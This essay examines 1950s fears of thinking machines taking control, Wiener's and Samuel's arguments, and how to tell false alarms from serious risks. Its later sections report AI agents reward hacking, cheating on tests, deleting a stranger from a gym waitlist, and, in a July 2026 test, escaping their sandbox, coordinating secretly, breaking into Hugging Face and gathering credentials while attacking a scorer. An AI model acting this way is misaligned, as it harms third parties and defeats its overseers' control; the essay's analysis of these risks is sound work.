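# The 1950s fear of a robot takeover, and how to tell speculative from serious technological risks

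## What was feared about thinking machines in the 1950s

In the decade after the Second World War, engineers in Britain and the United States built the first general-purpose electronic computers. A few scientists and a good part of the press warned that these machines might one day take control from people. No takeover followed, and some writers now argue that because an earlier generation panicked over thinking machines and was wrong, today's warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) should not slow the technology down. Whether that argument holds depends on what people feared, what reasons they gave, and what they wanted done about it. Here, *takeover* means that machines gain lasting control over decisions and people can no longer take it back.

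The computers that prompted these fears were few and unreliable. In June 1951 Maurice Wilkes, who designed Cambridge University's EDSAC computer, told BBC listeners that they could count the electronic digital computers then in operation on the fingers of one hand. The EDSAC contained 3,000 valves and in its early days typically ran for only minutes between failures, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). American manufacturers went from using seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 to 7,500 within ten years, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004).

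### Revolt, unemployment and loss of control

British newspapers began calling computers "electronic brains" in the autumn of 1946, when the National Physical Laboratory announced its plan for a machine named ACE. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, points out that no British computer worked yet. Magazines soon made the machines sound threatening. Atkinson (2017), in *‘The Robots are Coming!’*, takes his title from a 1953 article about a "horde of mechanical men" bent on changing our way of life. He also cites a warning in *Time* in 1955 that the new machines gave one man the computing ability of 25,000 trained mathematicians. Cartoonists drew computers with human features, and delegates at a 1956 cybernetics congress in Belgium wore a little yellow badge with a goose-stepping robot on it. The fear was that machines would acquire a will and turn on their makers, as the creature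 does in *Frankenstein*. None of the press pieces Atkinson quotes explains how a calculating machine would acquire a will.

A second fear was that machines would take people's jobs. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told BBC listeners in April 1951 that the price of a controlling machine would probably fall to some hundreds of pounds, roughly the cost of a single labourer and far less than that of a factory's whole workforce. He expected a few owners to make quick fortunes while their former employees had no jobs. By the middle of the century, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, automation had become "a hot topic in the media", and social scientists and policymakers argued over it too. Among the critics, Harrington (1965) wrote in *Statues of Daedalus* that ten men in 1964 could make as many automobile motor blocks as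 400 men had in 1954, and that growth in output per man-hour had risen from 2 percent a year between 1909 and 1947 to 3.1 percent a year between 1958 and 1963. Optimists replied that the same machines would raise productivity and free workers from drudgery.

The fear of losing jobs to machines is logically separate from the fear of a takeover, because owners who fully control their machines can still use them to put people out of work. Yet writers at the time moved directly from one fear to the other. In a 1949 book on computers that Atkinson quotes, Edmund Berkeley asked how people would control "these Frankensteins" and, in the next sentence, how anyone would earn a living.

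The third fear, that people would lose control of the machines they built and used, matters most for the later argument. This could happen whether or not the machines wished to rebel. Burck (1964) described two versions of this fear in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* Computers might become so intelligent that they left most people in a humiliating, inferior position. Or they might stay limited but decide small matters so well that people would let them decide large ones too, including moral ones. The second version could happen without any great advance in computers if the public were lazy.

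### Turing's forecast

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, stated the fear about control most bluntly. In his lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he disputed the common claim that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything it had met. When faced with a choice, it would look up what it had chosen in similar situations and whether the result was good or bad, then choose accordingly. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it using two keys, one standing for pleasure and one for pain. A tape of random digits would keep its development from depending wholly on its lessons.

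Turing discussed the consequences of thinking machines only in his last paragraph. He thought that once machines began to think, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect them to take control "at some stage", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing inferred control directly from superior ability, without discussing what the machines would be trying to do or how power would change hands, and he gave no more specific date.

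Turing returned to the subject in a radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951). He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He then compared the danger to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. *Mocking AI Panic*, a later essay, interprets the remark as dry humour that makes fun of the alarm more than it shares it. The comparison with pigs does sound like a joke. The earlier lecture is harder to read that way, although its appeal to a satirical novel leaves some room for doubt there too.

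Few people heard him in any case. The BBC's highbrow network, the Third Programme, drew about 90,000 listeners for a typical broadcast. One listener, who reviewed the talk for the BBC's weekly magazine, wrote that the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him and that he considered the term a misuse of words.

### Wiener's argument, step by step

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and he came back to the danger of thinking machines for fifteen years. In 1949 he wrote an essay for *The New York Times*, which never printed it. The surviving draft, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, already has his central idea: a machine does what it is asked, even when its owners should have asked for something else. He sounded less alarmed in a 1952 paper, where he wrote that machines had no independent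 will and threatened humanity only as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He gave the full argument in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) opens by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in.

His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move on a few factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to go through the record of past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the won games. It then plays on with the new weights.

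Suppose, using invented numbers, that move A wins one piece but loses three units of mobility, while move B wins nothing and adds two units. With weights of 6 for pieces and 1 for mobility, A scores 6 − 3 = 3 and B scores 2, so the machine plays A. If it then changes the weights to 4 and 2 based on its record of games, A scores 4 − 6 = −2 and B scores 4, so it plays B, though the programmer never told it to prefer that move. According to Wiener, a checkers machine could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of such practice, and to that extent it had escaped the programmer's fully effective control. He also acknowledged that the program was clumsy in the endgame and that chess machines played only at a fair amateur level.

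Perhaps people can in principle understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished the job. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, an off switch is no use to an operator who cannot tell in time that he ought to press it. This applies to Turing's remark about turning off the power, since someone has to recognise the strategic moment to do so.

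Wiener also warned that a machine may carry out the goal it was given with results its owner did not want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this danger to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as a factory's payment for the death of his son. Wiener concluded that people who start a fast machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

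His gravest case combines the three steps. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it needed would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed national survival.

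This chain of events does not require a machine with wishes of its own, so the claim differs from the robot stories. It is also a better claim than Turing's, because a critic can examine each step of the mechanism. But it does not show that machines would take over. The bottle maker is ruined, but his neighbours are fine. Only the war machine does irreversible harm, and in that case people have deliberately given it control of the button. Wiener went further in one passage, comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". This analogy is the weakest part of the paper because the slaves, unlike the bottle factory, had purposes of their own. Elsewhere he was more cautious, and expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of reasoning, at least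 for a long time.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener had built his case on the checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

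Samuel built this into a fuller case, which Burck reported at length. He said the program beat him because its perfect memory and great speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. It knew nothing that a human could not know. He expected programs that would change their own rules, and even change how they changed them, and machines that would design more powerful machines. But he argued that somebody must first show a machine how to do each of these things, which takes a deeper understanding than doing the task itself. Human understanding would therefore have to grow ahead of the machine's ability, and control would grow with it. If he was right, the progress that alarmed Wiener was evidence that people were keeping up.

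Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. *Fortune* added an estimate by others that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But by the article's own figures, ten billion cells would cost $500 million, and an average of a hundred connections each would add $10 billion. The total is smaller than the printed figure by a factor of nearly a hundred million, though $10.5 billion was still an enormous sum in 1964. Samuel's main reason for doubt was not the cost but that people did not know how the brain's connections work.

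Samuel's reply is nearly decisive against the robot stories, because he had written the most famous learning program in existence and could say exactly where its "intentions" came from. It is weaker against Wiener, whose example of the bottle factory ruins its owner because it has no will and follows his instructions exactly. The two men's real disagreement was over whether writing the rules amounts to understanding what they will produce. In the checkers example, the programmer supplies the factors and the method for adjusting the weights, but not the weights themselves, and he may not foresee them.

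The same dispute had already surfaced in the BBC talks of 1951, from which Jones compares three views. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician, cited Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's planned computer, as saying that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Max Newman of Manchester University had reservations, because even moderately long programs could become so complex that the person who wrote them could not predict how they would run. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he saw no need to suppose that people know what the consequences of their orders will be.

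Samuel's strongest reply was that if understanding must come before capability, unforeseen behaviour stays minor and correctable. But that premise is a prediction about how engineers will build their machines, and logic alone cannot settle it. If engineers could build a highly capable system without first understanding how it worked, his argument would no longer hold. Samuel knew of machines that strengthened their own connections after successful responses, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron at Cornell, but he doubted that such methods would get far without a better understanding of thought.

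### What anyone wanted done about it

*Restraint* covers any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology, from safety conditions through a temporary pause to a ban. The scientists who warned about thinking machines asked for very little restraint, and Turing asked for none. He expected opposition to the machines and likened it to the religious intolerance of Galileo's day. He thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. In 1960 Wiener objected to the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, and he asked scientists to imagine as fully as they could where those powers might lead.

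He was more specific in February 1964, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. He said a halt was impossible because no one can destroy the knowledge that computers can be built. But people could still decline to use particular machines in particular situations, just as a country that makes a new weapon need not use it at once. He singled out the programming of nuclear war by artificial measures of success as "top-level foolishness". He wanted systems that would tell commanders when not to push the button. He also said that talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to "Tin Mike".

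Other critics wanted more. Lewis Mumford, a historian and critic of technology, wrote in 1964 that society should cut back the whole technical system until it allowed human alternatives. He was criticising industrial and military organisation in general, including computers. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, an American group, foresaw unemployment so severe that the government would have to intervene on a massive scale. None of these people proposed a ban on computers. U.S. News & World Report raised the idea of a halt with Robert Fano, who directed MIT's largest computer project. Fano compared it to stopping a river on its way to the sea, saying that engineers can build dams to control the flow but anyone who tries to stop it will be swamped.

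Industry answered the public's worry with reassurance. In a 1960 newspaper headline, reproduced by Freethink, IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over man's world. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In October 1960 the American Machine & Foundry Company sponsored a television programme about an MIT computer that wrote short Westerns. Its press release quoted the project's leader, Douglas Ross, who called the chance of an electronic Euripides "infinitely negligible" and stressed that people had to tell the computer how to be intelligent. IBM sold computers, so its experts had an interest in calming customers. This is a reason to check Samuel's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

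### The argument built on the episode

In 1981 Samuel, by then at Stanford, looked back at Wiener's warnings for a mathematician who had asked him to comment on the 1952 paper. Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, Samuel (1981) wrote, and had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Freethink draws the line forward to the present: Wiener's prophecies did not come true, Butler's had not come true before him, and now a new set of experts claims that this time is different. Neither text spells out a rule for policy. The argument that people build on such histories runs roughly as follows:

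1. In the 1950s scientists and the press feared that thinking machines would take control from people.
2. No takeover happened.
3. So the fear was unfounded.
4. So fears of this kind should not hold technology back.

The first premise is true of Turing's lecture and of the magazine robots. It is only partly true of Wiener, who said the danger depended on how people used the machines, and it is not true of the fear that machines would take jobs. Anyone who uses the premise therefore has to say whose warning they mean. The second premise is the least controversial of the four, at least for takeover in the strict sense. Whether the more modest warnings have come true is a separate question.

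The last two lines need the most testing. Line 3 moves from "it did not happen" to "there was no good reason to fear it", but a fear can be reasonable even if the feared event never happens. A disaster correctly given one chance in ten will fail to occur nine times out of ten. Turing and Wiener also set no date by which a takeover should have occurred. Line 4 depends on two unstated assumptions: that today's fears resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, and that ignoring a true warning does no more harm than heeding a mistaken one. Neither line settles whether restraint would have been justified in the 1950s, given what people knew then.

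A *speculative risk* is a feared harm that nobody can rule out, but that has no worked-out mechanism and no evidence behind it. The robot uprising in the magazines of 1953 is a good example. A *serious risk* has a stated mechanism that survives expert criticism, and is likely enough to affect a decision. Some fears fall between the two. Wiener's had a mechanism, but Samuel disputed part of it and nobody had estimated how likely the harm was.

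A *false alarm* is a warning of a danger that did not exist. A warning is not a false alarm just because the harm never happened, since a real danger may pass by luck or because people took care. The opposite error is a *missed warning*, or false negative, which is a sound early warning that nobody acted on in time.

*Expected loss* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a badly specified production target has a 2 percent chance of costing the bottle maker $5 million, his expected loss is $100,000, and a $20,000 safeguard that removes the danger is worth buying even though he will probably never need it. Calculating expected loss requires a probability, and in the exchanges over takeover only Samuel offered anything like one, by comparing it to a whole nation having heart attacks at the same time.

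## Whether those fears were proved wrong

People who call the fear of thinking machines unfounded may mean that whoever gave the warning had no good grounds for it at the time, that the harm did not arrive by the date given, or that later evidence has shown the warning to be false. A warning can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

Suppose an engineer looks at a dam and, without measuring anything, says it will burst within ten years. If it bursts in year nine, she was only lucky. A colleague measures how much water seeps through the wall and makes the same prediction, and the dam bursts in year twelve. He was wrong about the date, but nobody would conclude from the eleven years without a burst that the dam had been safe. To show that he was wrong about the danger, someone would have had to find, for example, that the water came from a harmless spring nearby.

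Checking an old warning means writing down what its author claimed, under what condition and by what date, before looking at the record. For Turing and Wiener, the condition matters most. Turing's forecast applied only once machines could think, and Wiener wrote that the dominance of the machine would come nearer "if the machines become more and more efficient" and operate at a higher level. Neither man claimed that the computers of his own day could take over.

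The absence of very capable machines cannot refute a warning about what such machines would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1950 gave the warning a 10 percent chance of being true. As long as machines stayed weak, seventy years without a takeover were certain whether the warning was true or false, so those years leave the 10 percent unchanged. If the warning had instead implied an even chance of a takeover by 2020, seventy years without one would have lowered the estimate to about 5 percent (0.05 out of 0.95).

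Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, used the same reasoning against the sceptical philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology". Even if a task was too much for those machines, Papert argued, one could still ask how a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

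Turing warned that machines would take control "at some stage". He gave no date, so years without a takeover can't prove him wrong, but for the same reason his warning deserves little credit. A fair test needs some visible sign that machines have reached the level of ability he was warning about. After that, each year without a takeover would count against the warning.

Seven claims from the period compare with the record as follows.

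| Claim | Condition and date | Record up to 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will revolt (magazines) | No condition; soon | No revolt | Wrong by its date, and without grounds when made |
| A learning machine can outplay its programmer (Wiener) | 10 to 20 hours of practice; already happening in 1959 | True of checkers then and of chess later | Correct |
| A machine will play master-level chess (Wiener's friends) | 10 to 25 years, so 1970 to 1985 | Happened in about 1983 | Correct |
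| A machine will pass for a person in five minutes of questioning (Turing) | About 2000 | Happened in a 2025 study | About 25 years late |
| A machine will pursue the goal it was given, even when its owner meant something else (Wiener) | A machine that works toward a set goal; no date | Many documented cases | Correct, with limited harm so far |
| People will be too slow to intervene (Wiener) | A machine faster than its operators; no date | Happened for days in July 2026 | Correct in at least one serious case |
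| Machines will take control (Turing) | Machines overtake people; "at some stage" | No lasting loss of control | Has not happened, and nobody has shown it to be false |

### Chess and conversation

Wiener was not an expert, so he made no chess forecast of his own and passed on the estimate of friends who were working on the problem. He explained why chess would take longer than checkers. The opening in checkers resembles the middle of the game, so a machine can play most of the game with one strategy. Chess pieces start with very little room to move, so getting them into play needs a separate strategy. According to a note in an annotated edition of Wiener's paper, the actual wait was roughly 23 years. That gives 1983, when Belle, a chess machine built at Bell Laboratories, earned a master's rating.

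The sceptics of the time were less accurate about chess. According to Papert, who was hostile to him, Dreyfus held that programs for chess and similar tasks had stagnated and could improve little further. A machine beat Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* described what he called the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

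Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel, and analysed 1,023 rounds. In each round an interrogator wrote to a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes. One of the programs was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large language model, which is a program that learns to produce language from vast amounts of text. When the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, so they were right in only 27 percent of rounds, far below Turing's ceiling of 70 percent. Without that persona, interrogators were right in 64 percent of rounds, which still meets his forecast, though the undergraduates alone were right in 72 percent, which just misses it.

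According to Jones and Bergen, no program had passed in the previous 75 years, so Turing's prediction came true a quarter of a century late. His threshold of 30 percent was also fairly low. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled the same interrogators 23 percent of the time. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of rounds and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a Turing test in Finnish, a smaller language in which the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. The judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The sample is small, but even if all three undecided judges had guessed correctly, 56 percent of the answers would have been right.

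Machines can now do several things that people once offered as proof of thought, so it is harder to argue than in 1981, or even 2015, that the condition in Turing's warning lies in the remote future. These tests don't otherwise bear on the takeover warning, because a program can pass for a stranger in five minutes of chat without controlling anything.

### Goals taken literally

AI developers now call a close relative of Wiener's bottle-factory problem *reward hacking*. They train many systems by reinforcement learning, scoring each system's attempts and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If an unintended trick scores well, the training makes it more common too.

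OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two examples. About ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. More recently, OpenAI asked an *agent*, a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human involvement, to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score.

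Such behaviour is no longer rare. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, found that agents had cheated in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, according to a published summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026).

This also happens outside laboratories. Sostav's *ИИ-агенты все чаще выходят за рамки инструкций пользователей*, a Russian account of an article in The Guardian, describes an Australian who asked an agent to help him get into a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and deleted another customer from the waiting list to move its user up. The user had not authorised this, and the agent could not put the other customer back. The harm was trivial, but the incident closely followed Wiener's pattern.

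The reassurances of the 1960s deserve the same check as the warnings. Burck wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program. That was true of the boat-racing program, which still left the course. Samuel's argument that human understanding would stay ahead of the machine's ability was stronger, but OpenAI's experience is evidence against it. The company's staff found only by searching old records that complicated forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run, and that the training had reinforced them. The resulting model was the main one behind the most serious incident so far.

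### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. But agents found ways to reach each other and the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. Over the following days they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

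OpenAI let outside investigators from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seems to have been aimed more at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than at stealing answers.

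The test was part of the cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. They assumed the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

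None of this looks like the revolt in the magazines. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wiener's bottle factory doesn't quite fit either, because the factory pursued its actual instruction, whereas these agents pursued a mistaken guess about how someone would mark their work. METR also found agents that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. OpenAI found some that had stopped reasoning about their task and were collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the others. This is closer to what people feared about control, because such access is useful for almost any goal. Other agents refused to join, and one described the attack in its written reasoning as "clearly unethical".

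The dates give the clearest support for Wiener's claim about slow human reactions. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the company's security staff dealt with an outage the agents had caused, but the people in charge did not know about the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The new message board appeared on 8 July, the break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face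 had already done so.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in those eight days, but it did not know that it needed to, which was Wiener's point about the off switch. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The delay therefore resulted from how one company had set up its tests, and a better set-up would probably have made it much shorter.

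METR's investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

People did regain control, and nothing in the public record of 2025 and 2026 comes close to a takeover. Much of the activity died down on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. After the alarm on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs, and it later locked away the model that had driven most of the attack.

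### Wrong or early

One reading of this history is that the fears were wrong. Samuel (1981) supports it by noting how badly even Wiener foresaw the details. In 1952 Wiener did not think that machines would soon translate languages or do the work of file clerks without human help, and he expected automatic factories to come sooner. The reverse happened. Nearly everyone had underestimated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world, and especially to give it sight. Wiener's record over those thirty years is a reason to be cautious about his warnings of a more distant catastrophe. Samuel also objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings", and much of the evidence from 2026 does concern human failings. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all had incidents in which their models got into real computer systems without permission.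 All three companies traced the cause to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" is another unhelpful way of treating software as a person and that it obscures the important issues.

The other reading is that the fears were early, and that Turing and Wiener described a real danger several decades before anyone could build the machines that would pose it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in India that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. The same article cites a United Nations scientific panel that defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control for some days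 in July. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The dated forecasts also support this reading to some extent, since machines met the chess forecast on time and the imitation game forecast late.

Neither reading fits every claim. The magazines were wrong about the robots by any standard. Wiener was early about machines' goals and about human operators being too slow, because both problems now occur in practice and engineers spend a good deal of money on them. The main dispute is about takeover. People could reverse the incidents so far once they noticed them, and the "early" reading still has to explain how such incidents would lead to one that people could not reverse. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing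 control* raises the question of how far the incidents support the stronger claim, which company heads now cite in calls for slower development. The incidents show that agents can get past barriers and work together against their instructions, but not that agents could keep what they had gained after people started to look for them. The "wrong" reading also has a gap, because it assumes that people will keep noticing in time, and in July they took more than a week to notice.

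Later incidents could help show whether the fears were wrong or just early, if someone counted them properly. Sostav reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a research project, recorded 338 public cases in July 2026 of AI acting against its user's instructions, almost twice as many as in June. The researchers warn that the list is incomplete and that nobody should treat the cases as an uprising. They cannot say how many times agents ran without trouble, so the rate of incidents is unknown. If, for example, there were 169 incidents in 10 million runs in June, the rate was about 17 per million. With 20 million runs in July, the rate would be the same and only the use of agents would have grown. With 11 million, the rate would have risen to about 31 per million, and the case that the fears were early would be stronger.

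## What a record of false alarms shows

The robot scare of the 1950s is one of many alarms about new technologies, and people who cite it usually have the others in mind too. Their case is strongest when it rests on all of them together. If people raise an alarm about nearly every new technology, and most of the technologies turn out to be fine, an alarm about the next one is poor evidence of danger.

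There are also reasons to expect alarms where no danger exists. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that disputes many health warnings, collected examples in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The review argues that whether people banned a product or forgot their fears generally depended on the product's role in their daily lives, and had little to do with the size of the risk. It also says that in some cases the people making the charges knew or should have known that the evidence showed no risk. If that is right, a sceptic has good reason to ignore both the panic and the ban that sometimes follows it.

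### The coffee argument

In debate, people often reduce this case to one example. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to a Substack essay by algon33, and the writer Daniel Jeffries has defended that kind of argument. The argument is that kings and queens once thought coffee houses were dangerous, but coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too.

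Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the coffee story gives no reason to put AI in one group rather than the other. He compared the coffee argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly believed halibut were not fish.

Alexander then noticed that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before another physicist, Leo Szilard, worked out how one might happen. Russell uses the story to warn against being too sure that superintelligent machines are impossible. Alexander had found this persuasive, but he admitted that it has the same form as the coffee argument: experts were wrong about one thing, so they may be wrong about another.

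Rutherford was also more careful than the story suggests. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him telling a scientific meeting in 1933 that anyone who said people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. That was true. Szilard's idea needed an element that gives off two neutrons when one neutron strikes it, and Szilard knew of none. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium only at the end of 1938.

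A single example can refute someone who claims to be completely certain, but few people do. It may also remind readers of many similar cases they already know. Alexander argues that someone then has to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he lists tobacco, lead in petrol and OxyContin among the dangers that people took too lightly. How the example was found also matters. If a supporter of Russia says that Russia has good tanks, listeners learn almost nothing about who will win a war, because anyone looking for a Russian strength would have found one. The same fact would be slight evidence if the speaker had picked an aspect of the war at random.

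The coffee example is also flawed because the kings and queens were right to fear that coffee houses would breed revolution. Alexander notes that people who met there helped bring about both the Glorious Revolution and the French one. algon33 makes the same point about textile machines, which did put weavers out of work, and about books, which did reduce the number of people who could recite epic poems. The essay concedes that the old critics exaggerated the ruin and missed many of the benefits. Whether such a warning counts as a false alarm depends on what the compiler of the list checks, because the predicted event often happened and later generations decided that they didn't mind.

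### How much an alarm should change the estimate

We can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to calculate how much an alarm should raise our estimate of the chance of danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 2,000 new technologies, or 5 percent, are dangerous. People raise an alarm about 90 of the dangerous ones. Because they frighten easily, they also raise one about 950 of the 1,900 harmless ones, or 50 percent. Only 90 of the 1,040 alarms are therefore about a real danger, so hearing an alarm raises the chance of danger from 5 percent to about 9 percent.

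The general formula is

chance of danger given the warning = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the chance before the warning, *r* is the share of real dangers that attract a warning of this kind, and *f* is the share of harmless technologies that attract one. Here that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.475), or 0.087.

The sceptic is right so far, because a rise of four percentage points would rarely change anyone's mind. But warnings differ in quality. Suppose some describe a mechanism for the harm that critics have tested and failed to refute, and such warnings exist for 60 percent of the dangerous technologies and 5 percent of the harmless ones. That gives 60 warnings about dangerous technologies and 95 about harmless ones. A technology with such a warning then has a 60 in 155 chance of being dangerous, or about 39 percent.

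The difference comes from the ratio of *r* to *f*. An ordinary alarm is 1.8 times as common for dangerous technologies as for harmless ones, while a warning with a tested mechanism is 12 times as common. Multiplying the two ratios would count the alarm twice, since everyone who publishes a mechanism is also raising an alarm, and would wrongly increase the figure from 39 to 53 percent.

The 39 percent chance of danger assumes that critics let through a mechanism for only 5 percent of harmless technologies. If more lenient critics let one through for 20 percent, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Anyone who relies on a mechanism therefore has to show that it was strictly tested. In the 1950s, the magazine robots deserved to be treated as an ordinary alarm. Wiener's warning deserved more attention, though nobody had tested his mechanism on a machine more capable than a checkers program.

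### Warnings that researchers have checked

Alexander suspected that nobody had compared the number of needless panics with the number of ignored dangers, and that perhaps nobody could. A few researchers have come fairly close to doing so for health and environmental hazards.

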